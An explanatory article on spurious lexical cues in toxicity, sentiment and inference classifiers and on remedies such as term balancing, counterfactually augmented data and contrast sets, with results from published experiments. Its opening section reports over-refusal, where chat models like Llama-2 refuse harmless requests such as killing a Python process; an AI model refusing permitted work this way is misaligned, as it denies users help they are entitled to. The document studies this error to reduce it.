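# Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets as remedies for spurious lexical cues

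## What is a spurious lexical cue, and what kinds of data are meant to remove it?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or harmless. Developers usually build one by training a statistical model on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, adjusting the model until its outputs match those labels. The model can use anything in the texts that helps predict the label, and single words often help a great deal. A spurious lexical cue is a word or phrase that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct label. Researchers have tried to remove such cues by changing the training data, first for classifiers and more recently for the language models behind chat assistants.

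A well-known example comes from online comment moderation. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early classifiers that gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, because "gay" was far more common in the training data's toxic comments than in its comments overall.

Chat assistants make a similar mistake. A programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, answered this question after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers) by apologizing that it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities". When a model refuses a harmless request like this, the error is called a false refusal. The opposite error, harmful compliance, occurs when a model fulfils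 a request it should have refused.

In both cases, a word that often accompanies harm outweighed the rest of the sentence. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call this "lexical overfitting" and suppose that words like "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety training data. They could not check because Meta had published no details of that data, whereas Dixon and colleagues could count the words in theirs. The two errors look alike in the models' outputs and probably have the same cause. The error has also occurred in a newer model, at least in the laboratory. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and one version refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. This experiment on a small model does not show how often commercial assistants now make the same error.

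### When is a cue spurious?

"Spurious" is hard to define because a learning algorithm exploits every association between the text and the label, and ordinary statistical learning has no basis for calling some of them illegitimate. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) therefore borrow a test from causal inference, under which a feature is spurious if the label still applies after the feature is changed. If "tall" replaces "gay" in "I am a gay man", the comment is still harmless, so "gay" is a spurious cue. "Love" in "I love this film" is not spurious, because the label "positive" no longer fits once the word is changed to "hate".

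Spurious associations arise under two conditions, according to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021). A third factor must be associated with both the text and the label, and its association with the label must be one that may not hold in other data. In the survey's example, a classifier predicts a diagnosis from the text of patient records. Hospitals differ in how often they see the disease and in how their doctors write. The classifier learns to predict the disease from the writing style of a hospital with many cases, and it fails on records from a hospital that was not in the training data.

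Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, define a robust feature as a property of the text whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets. Defining features by stability mostly picks out the same words as defining them by cause, but not always. For example, "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, so its weight shifts between datasets. Feder and colleagues still do not call it spurious, because the word bears directly on the sentiment.

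*Competency Problems* (2021) takes a stricter view. It assumes that in a language understanding problem, no single feature should by itself give any information about the label. This applies even to "amazing", which may well go with praise in any fair sample of real film reviews. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, so counting correlations cannot identify the harmful ones, and someone who knows the subject has to choose them. He adds that a word can matter without correlating with the label. For instance, inserting "not" can reverse a review's verdict even if "not" is equally common in praise and complaint. The objection seems right to me in practice, but it means that a remedy that starts from a list of suspect words is limited by the quality of that list.

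### Tasks and datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three tasks. Sentiment analysis classifies a text, usually a review, as positive or negative. Toxicity detection classifies a comment as toxic or not, and Dixon and colleagues' raters understood "toxic" to mean "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Natural language inference (NLI) labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true.

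Four datasets recur:

- IMDb holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each with a positive or negative label.
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, pairs photo captions as premises with hypotheses that crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) wrote for them.
- MNLI, also called MultiNLI, applies the same procedure to premises from a range of genres.
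- BoolQ is a question-answering dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 9,427 training examples in Joshi and He's experiments.

### Words that give away the label

The classic demonstration of spurious lexical cues concerns SNLI. Each crowd worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The example that accompanied the instructions paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three hypotheses: there are animals outdoors (entailment), some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

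Judging an inference requires both the premise and the hypothesis, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. They used fastText, a simple model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

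To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of the label. Adding 100 to every raw count beforehand kept rare words from reaching the top of the list by accident. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were typical of entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to add descriptive words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or a reason introduced by "because". Words typical of contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping" and "cat".

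These cues are traces of people working quickly, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. People can write something certainly true by replacing "dog" with "animal", or something certainly false by adding a negation or saying the subject is asleep, which rules out most other activities. "Cat" was probably an easy way to contradict the many photographs of dogs. Some habits may come from the instructions, whose example contained both "animals" and "outdoors". Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most informative words were not very frequent, so the accuracy of 67% came from many small cues, and banning a short list of words would not have eliminated it.

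Language models produce such cues too, not just hurried people. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Newer models may write with more variety, but researchers are still studying the negation cue in SNLI itself. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model given only hypotheses.

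To test whether stronger classifiers also exploit these words, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an Easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a Hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. Three of the strongest NLI models of the time scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the whole test set, above 92% on the Easy part, and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap implies that the models relied on the give-away words, but not exclusively, since a model that used nothing else would have failed on nearly all of the Hard part.

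### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Developers normally evaluate a model by dividing a collection of texts at random, training on the larger part and testing on the rest. This can expose a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on spurious cues, because a random division puts the same cues in both parts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SNLI, where "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in either the training set or the test set. A model that learns never to answer "entailment" when "cat" appears therefore gains accuracy on the test set, even though the rule is wrong.

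*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple visual example in which a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller, and stars and moons always appear in different parts of the frame. The network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source can't show which rule it learned, because all three rules give the same answers there. Testing on pictures with the objects moved showed that a standard network had learned position.

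Researchers therefore also measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source than the training data. Joshi and He, for instance, train on SNLI and test on MNLI. But testing on a new source exposes a model's reliance on a cue only if the cue fails there. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both SNLI and MNLI, and negation words such as "nothing" are associated with contradiction in both. A model that relies on negation may keep much of its advantage on MNLI, so a good OOD score is weaker evidence that a model avoids spurious cues when the two datasets were collected in the same way.

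### Three remedies applied to one sentence

A lexical cue arises from how often a word appears with each label, not from any single example. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels, which means adding data. They warn against deleting the examples that a cue gives away. If one removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in the neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its presence would then rule out contradiction.

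There are two ways to add it and a related way to test the result. The table shows each applied to "I am a gay man", with invented companion sentences.

| Remedy | Companion to "I am a gay man" (harmless) | Where the companion goes |
|---|---|---|
| Term balancing | "The gay couple next door keep bees" (harmless) | Training data |
| Counterfactually augmented data | "I hate that gay man" (toxic) | Training data, beside the original |
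| Contrast set | "I hate that gay man" (toxic) | Test data only, beside the original |

Term balancing, the method of Dixon and colleagues, adds non-toxic examples containing a given word to the training set until texts with that word are toxic about as often as texts in general. Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and "gay" occurs in 20, of which 15 are toxic. Comments with the word are then toxic 75% of the time, compared with 10% for all comments. Adding 130 non-toxic comments with the word means that 15 of 150 are toxic, which matches the original 10%. The method only helps with words that someone has already identified.

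Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) consists of original texts plus copies with label-flipping edits, which are minimal edits that change the correct label. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make these edits for IMDb and SNLI, asking them to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. If editors flip the label of every one of the 1,000 comments in the earlier example but leave "gay" wherever it appears, the word occurs in 40 comments. Of these, 20 are toxic (the 15 toxic originals and the 5 harmless ones that the editors made toxic). Half of the enlarged dataset is also toxic, so the PMI of "gay" with either label is exactly zero. The same holds for every word the editors left alone, so nobody needs to list the suspected spurious words. The remaining signal is in what the editors changed, so much depends on the perturbation types they used, meaning categories of edit such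 as adding a negation, changing a number or replacing a word.

CAD and term balancing also enlarge the training set, and more data of any kind tends to help, so a fair test needs a size-matched baseline: a model trained on the same number of ordinary, unedited examples.

A contrast set is a small group of near-identical test items, usually with different correct labels, built around one original test item. It can contain the same sentences as counterfactually augmented data, but Gardner and colleagues keep them out of training, where they might teach the model new shortcuts. Both sentences in the table contain "gay" but have different labels, so a rule that looks only at this word gives both the same label and gets one wrong. Gardner and colleagues therefore score each group as a whole, using contrast consistency, which is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every item right.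 Feder and colleagues class such tests as sensitivity tests, because the correct label changes and the model's output should change with it. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man", and checks that the output stays the same.

The scheme also applies to language models, with "refuse" and "answer" as the labels. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a benign look-alike prompt, a harmless request whose wording resembles a harmful one. Adding it to the safety training data with a helpful answer is a loose form of term balancing for "kill". If developers also add "How can I kill a person?" with a refusal, the two prompts form an edited pair, as in CAD. Röttger and colleagues use such pairs only for testing, which makes them contrast sets.

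## Does adding harmless examples of identity terms stop a classifier from flagging them?

Term balancing made a toxicity classifier treat identity terms more evenly in the experiment that introduced the method, but it removed less than a third of the unevenness. Later work found larger improvements for the words and kinds of text that the added data covered, and little or none for others.

### The Wikipedia experiment

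Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They trained a convolutional neural network, which picks out short patterns of words, to predict whether raters had labeled a comment toxic. They also listed 51 identity terms by hand and counted how often each occurred. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. The figures for "homosexual" were 0.8% and 0.2%, and for "queer" 0.3% and 0.06%. But "atheist" was about as common in toxic comments (0.09%) as overall (0.10%).

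From these shares one can estimate how often a comment with the word "gay" was toxic. Bayes' rule gives:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The 9.6% is the toxic share of the test set, which came from the same source. About 58% of the comments with "gay" were therefore toxic, six times the share for comments in general. About 640 comments contained the word, and about 370 of them were toxic. For those 370 to make up only 9.6% of the comments with the word, there would have to be about 3,830 such comments, so the data lacked about 3,200 harmless ones.

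This estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded. If "gay" occurred in 2.5% or 3.5% of toxic comments, the number of texts needed would be about 2,600 or 3,800. The same calculation gives about 770 texts for "homosexual" and 310 for "queer". The total for the three words is about 4,300, which is close to the 4,620 texts that Dixon and colleagues added for all their terms.

Harmless comments with these words were rare on the talk pages, so the team used passages from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed were harmless. The team checked 1,000 passages, and 99.5% were harmless. The assumption saved the work of labeling the rest.

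The added passages also had to be the right length. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the network was sensitive to length. If all the added passages had been long, it might have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and kept flagging it in short ones. Dixon and colleagues therefore grouped the texts by length and balanced each term within each group.

Any improvement in the balanced model could have had another cause, because the model had seen more text than the original, including encyclopedia prose, which is calmer than talk-page argument. To rule this out, the team trained a control model on the original comments plus 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. If extra data or a calmer style were enough, the control would improve as much as the balanced model. The team trained each model ten times because results vary between training runs.

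### What the balancing changed

Dixon and colleagues measured overall performance on an ordinary test set of 31,866 talk-page comments. To compare identity terms, they wrote harmless sentence templates ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___"), then filled the blanks with each term. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term goes into the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms comes from the terms themselves.

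The main measure starts from the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that a model labels toxic:

False positive equality difference = Σ | FPR − FPRₜ |, summed over all terms t

Here FPR is the false positive rate for the whole template set, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences with term t. The sum is zero if every term has the same rate. The false negative equality difference is the same sum calculated with false negative rates, the share of toxic sentences that a model misses. Both measures need a cut-off score above which a comment counts as toxic, and the team chose the score at which the two error rates were equal on the ordinary test set. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no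 better than chance.

| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random control | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Balancing reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, while adding random passages slightly increased it. The improvement therefore came from the identity terms in the added passages rather than the extra text. AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001. The differences in false negatives also shrank, which suggests that adding only harmless examples did not teach the model to overlook abuse aimed at particular groups.

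Each term can add at most 1 to the total, so a single model tested on 51 terms cannot score above 51. The published totals are higher, so they are probably sums over the ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11.

Most of the gap thus remained. The measure also records only how evenly a model treats the terms, not how often it is wrong, so a model that flagged every harmless sentence would get the best possible score, zero. The balanced model's higher AUC on the templates suggests that it did not become more even in that way. But template sentences are short and blunt, while real comments are often longer and less direct. The test also used the same hand-made list of terms as the remedy, so it does not show how the model treats words missing from that list.

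### From templates to real comments

Dixon and colleagues also introduced a measure called pinned AUC, which most of the same team criticised a year later. To compute it for "gay", one mixes equal numbers of sentences containing the word and sentences from the whole test set, then measures the classifier's AUC on the mixture. Pinned AUC falls if harmless sentences with "gay" score higher than toxic sentences about other groups.

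Pinned AUC also depends on what share of the sentences with the identity term are toxic. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) randomly deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test, leaving 1,136 of the 1,514 sentences with that word. Over 100 such deletions, the average pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggested less bias even though the model was unchanged. The score rose because the deletions gave less weight to the only comparison that reveals the bias, between harmless sentences with the word and toxic sentences without it. The original results still hold because exactly half of the template sentences for each term were toxic, but pinned AUC can mislead on real comments, which are rarely so balanced.

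The replacement metric, called background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC, measures only the probability that a toxic comment without the term scores higher than a harmless comment with it. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) applied it to the first and sixth versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The developers had used term balancing for the sixth version but not the first.

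| Term in template sentences | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version's 0.43 for "homosexual" is worse than chance. More often than not, it rated a harmless sentence containing that word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. The sixth version ranked most such pairs correctly, though it still did worse on "gay" than on other terms.

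Borkan and colleagues then used 1.8 million real comments from online forums. Crowd workers had marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them, including indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better than the first for most groups. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The developers had added most of their harmless examples to short comments, where the imbalance was greatest. They had added no examples for black or Asian people, and results for these two groups did not improve even on short comments.

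This comparison lacks a random control, and two versions of a commercial product may differ in more than one respect. Still, the scores improved mainly where the developers had added data, as one would expect if the added data caused the improvement. Longer comments and other groups therefore benefited little.

Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020), in *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, used machine-written text instead of encyclopedia passages. They prompted a language model trained on news, fairy tales and literature with single identity words from a list of 214, and added the 25,000 resulting texts to about 80,000 social media comments. A summary score built from measures like BPSN AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.65. This gain is small for so much added data, and without a comparison model trained on 25,000 texts about other subjects, we can't tell how much of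 it came from the identity words.

### Swapping the term and keeping the label

Another way to weaken the link between a word and a label is to copy training comments, replace one identity term with another, and keep the label. For example, "Some people are gay" becomes "Some people are straight", and both are labeled harmless. Unlike a label-flipping edit, the swap is meant to leave the correct label unchanged.

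Swapping identity terms spreads the association with toxicity evenly over the listed words, while term balancing dilutes it. Suppose "gay" occurs in 20 comments, 15 of them toxic, and "straight" in another 20, 2 of them toxic. If a copy of every comment is added with the two words swapped, each word occurs in 40 comments, 17 of them toxic. Both words now have the same toxicity rate, but that rate is 43%, which may be far above the average for the whole dataset.

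Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, with and without added copies that had their identity terms swapped. Without the copies, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. With the copies, the probabilities were 82% and 11%. The average change in score when one identity term replaced another fell only from 0.140 to 0.127 on real harmless comments, and it rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences.

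A stronger method, counterfactual logit pairing, uses the same pairs but adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × Σ | g(x) − g(x′) |

Here x is a comment, x′ is its swapped copy, g is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly pushes the model to score the pair alike, whereas extra examples do so only indirectly. With λ = 5, the gap on real harmless comments dropped to 0.002, and AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed.

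Neither method reduced the gap much for words outside the training list. Garg and colleagues trained on 35 terms, including "gay" and "Muslim", and set aside others, including "Christian", for testing. For the terms set aside, the gap was 0.091 in the baseline, 0.087 after training with swapped copies, and 0.076 with the strongest penalty.

Swapping identity terms also assumes that the original label stays correct, which is sometimes false. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so giving the swapped copy the same label teaches the model something wrong. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline caught and the model with the strongest penalty missed, and only 20 that the baseline missed and the penalized model caught. They judged that in 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. The additional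 misses did not show up in the overall AUC because comments with identity terms are a small part of the data.

Results were much better on the narrower problem of gender bias. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist, and found that such models could label "You are a good woman" as sexist. They swapped male and female words throughout the training data and tested on 1,152 template sentences. For one type of recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, the false positive equality difference between male and female terms fell from 0.254 to 0.040. It fell to 0.027 when the network also started from word representations with gender stereotypes removed. AUC on the original test set fell from 0.887 to 0.879 with swapping alone, and to 0.873 with both changes.

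With only two groups and a fixed list of paired words, swapping makes the training data almost symmetrical, which nearly guarantees equal treatment but not accuracy. On the template sentences, the network's AUC rose only from 0.633 to 0.657, so it still confused abusive and harmless sentences, but now did so equally for men and women. First training the network on a larger and less skewed collection of abusive tweets raised the AUC on the templates to 0.761 but lowered the equality difference only to 0.181. A developer who wants fewer harmless sentences flagged, as well as an even distribution of errors, has to check both figures.

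### Does a longer list solve the problem?

If these remedies help only with listed words, one response is to lengthen the list. *TIDE* (2023) introduces TIDAL, a lexicon of 15,123 English identity terms, counting variants and phrases such as "gay man". Dixon and colleagues had used about 50. Over 13,000 of the TIDAL terms concern race, nationality or ethnicity, and the rest concern religion, sexual orientation or gender.

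*TIDE* includes a rerun of the Wikipedia experiment that used the lexicon to find harmless passages for whole groups, not just single keywords. The share of toxic texts and the model's performance both became more even across groups, but overall performance fell. Generating swapped copies from the lexicon gave the highest AUC and the most equal results. These copies replaced a term with some of the least similar terms for the same kind of identity, and left out comments where the identity probably affected the label, as in "That's so gay". A broad list therefore seems to work best when someone also decides which comments are safe to edit.

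Even a lexicon of 15,000 terms leaves out words that only suggest a group, such as "temple", and phrases like "same-sex marriage". Some terms are also ambiguous, such as "black", which can be a colour or a race. When the researchers used grammar to tell such meanings apart, their tool missed more of the real mentions of identity. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) changes the training procedure instead of the data. It discourages the model from concentrating on a few words, so researchers don't need to list the words in advance.

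### Dialect and wrong labels

Some cues are not identity terms. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied tweets in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on a standard dataset of 86,000 tweets flagged 16.8% of the harmless ones in this dialect. Swearing was a stronger cue. The classifier flagged 65% of harmless tweets with swear words, which people often use among friends or for emphasis, compared with 10% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group in neutral terms.

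Adding harmless examples of "gay" or "Muslim" would not fix either error. Dialect shows in spelling, grammar and many ordinary words, so there is no short list of terms to balance. Some of the training labels are also wrong. For example, annotators marked as toxic a tweet that complained about "a bad texter" and used the words "bruh" and "yo ass". Term balancing adds examples without correcting the existing labels, so mislabelled tweets stay in the data.

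Zhou and colleagues found that correcting labels worked better than a training method designed to discount dialect, which lowered the false positive rate on these tweets only to 16.1%. To correct the labels, they had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels and lowered the false positive rate to 12.7%. The researchers checked 50 of the changes themselves and agreed with 84% of them.

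On a separate set of tweets by users who had stated their race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. After relabelling, the figures were 10.6% and 6.9%. The gap narrowed, but reading it as bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Zhou and colleagues warn against using machine rewriting this way in practice, and present their results as evidence that label quality matters more than sophisticated training on flawed labels.

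### Current moderation systems

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five widely used commercial moderation services, found that they still relied heavily on identity terms. They tended to flag harmless descriptions that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed hate speech in coded language that named no group, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ or disabled people. Harmless examples of identity terms address the false positives, but they do not teach a model to recognise abuse that contains none of these terms.

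*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) audits four services, from OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai, and reports significant problems with robustness, meaning that small changes to a text could change the verdict. Some of those changes may have altered how harmful the text was, so not every changed verdict was an error. Such audits also cannot show whether term balancing failed or the company never used it, because outsiders do not see the training data.

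Results for one classifier may not apply to another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama-Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. Llama-Guard's categories give more weight to privacy and intellectual property, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as unsafe.

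Perspective is still the best-documented case of term balancing in a deployed product. However, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports that Perspective's retirement has been announced, so outside researchers may soon be unable to repeat the comparison between its versions.

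## How are label-flipping edits collected, and what did the first experiment show?

Term balancing helped mainly with words that someone had listed. Label-flipping edits need no list, but people have to write them. When Kaushik and colleagues added crowd workers' edits of IMDb reviews to the training data, sentiment classifiers became much more accurate on edited reviews and usually more accurate on text from other websites. For natural language inference, the team tested only on SNLI and edited versions of it, so that half of the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of text.

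### Collecting the edits

The workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Each worker saw a review and a new label, and was told to edit the review so that the new label described it accurately, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Without the last instruction, a worker could have turned a complaint about a horror film into praise for a romance, and genre would still have correlated with the label.

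Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest 20% of IMDb reviews to keep the work manageable, then drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every edit and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They accepted no edit for 60 reviews. They paired each of the other 2,440 with one of its accepted edits, chosen at random. They used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

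Two workers who edited the same review mostly changed different parts of it. The team measured agreement by dividing the number of positions both workers changed by the number at least one changed. Agreement was 25.5% overall, and fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words, counting punctuation marks as words, to 16.2% for the longest reviews. A long review can be reversed in many ways, so a single edit identifies only some of the words that carry its sentiment.

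An SNLI pair has three possible labels and two sentences that a worker can change, so each pair needed four edits. In one task, workers left the premise alone and wrote two new hypotheses, one for each of the other labels. In another, they left the hypothesis alone and wrote two new premises. Three other workers then checked whether each new label was right. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and decided the remaining cases themselves. They kept a pair only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 original pairs with 6,664 edits for training, and 400 original pairs with 1,600 edits for testing.

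In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence. The team paid 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check. It spent $10,778.14 in total, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 edits in the final datasets. At five minutes each, the two edits for all 2,500 reviews would have taken more than 400 hours. Researchers have since prompted language models to write such edits for IMDb and SNLI, as in *iFlip* (2026).

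### What the workers changed

One reviewer called the film *Election* "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating". A worker changed this to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and left the title and the genre in place. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the film reviews:

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
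| Inserting modifiers | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Recasting fact as hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "realistic" | "'realistic' (who are they kidding?)" |
| Weakening with qualifiers | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
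| Changing perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Some of these edits leave a word of praise in a negative review, as in "supposed to be fantastic". A classifier that only counts such words gets the edited review wrong, even though "fantastic" is not a spurious cue.

The SNLI edits were shorter. One premise described an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicted it. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" made it an entailment, and "The man wears bifocals" made it neutral. Besides adding or removing a negation, workers changed numbers, replaced people or places, removed actions, added details or relationships, and wrote hypotheses about things the premise did not mention. When they edited premises,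 they often added or removed evidence, or replaced a word with a more general one, such as "woman" with "person".

When workers edited hypotheses, they kept the habits that had put give-away words into SNLI. "No" was among the ten words they inserted most often when they turned an entailed or neutral hypothesis into a contradiction. Editing the premise avoids this problem because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. For example, "sleeping" was typical of contradictions in SNLI's hypotheses. It was also among the words workers most often added to a premise to turn a contradiction into an entailment, presumably because the hypothesis already contained it.

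### Training on one kind of review and testing on the other

Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of classifier. Two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, add up evidence from individual words and ignore word order. The third, a Bi-LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and learned only from the reviews. The other two started from networks already trained on large amounts of other text. One was a recurrent network that used word representations from ELMo, and the other was BERT, a Google language model that the team fine-tuned on the reviews.

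A classifier that uses the words that express sentiment should do about equally well on original and edited reviews. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that three of the classifiers labelled correctly. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / edited | Bi-LSTM: original / edited | BERT: original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
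| 1,707 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

When trained only on original reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 79.3% on originals but 55.7% on edited reviews. When trained only on edited reviews, it scored 89.1% on those but 62.5% on originals, so edited reviews are not simply harder. Training on both kinds raised its scores to 92.0% on edited reviews and 81.5% on originals (the paper's text gives 81.7%). BERT, trained on originals, dropped only from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining had included a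 great deal of text in which the spurious patterns of film reviews did not hold.

More original reviews were a poor substitute for edits. Training the Bi-LSTM on eleven times as many originals raised its score on edited reviews from 55.7% to 68.0%. Adding 1,707 edits to those 19,000 originals raised it further, to 79.5%.

The fairest way to measure how the edits affect accuracy on original reviews is to compare training on the mixture of originals and edits with training on the same number of reviews, 3,400, all of them originals. The mixture lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 points for BERT, but raised it by between 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other three classifiers.

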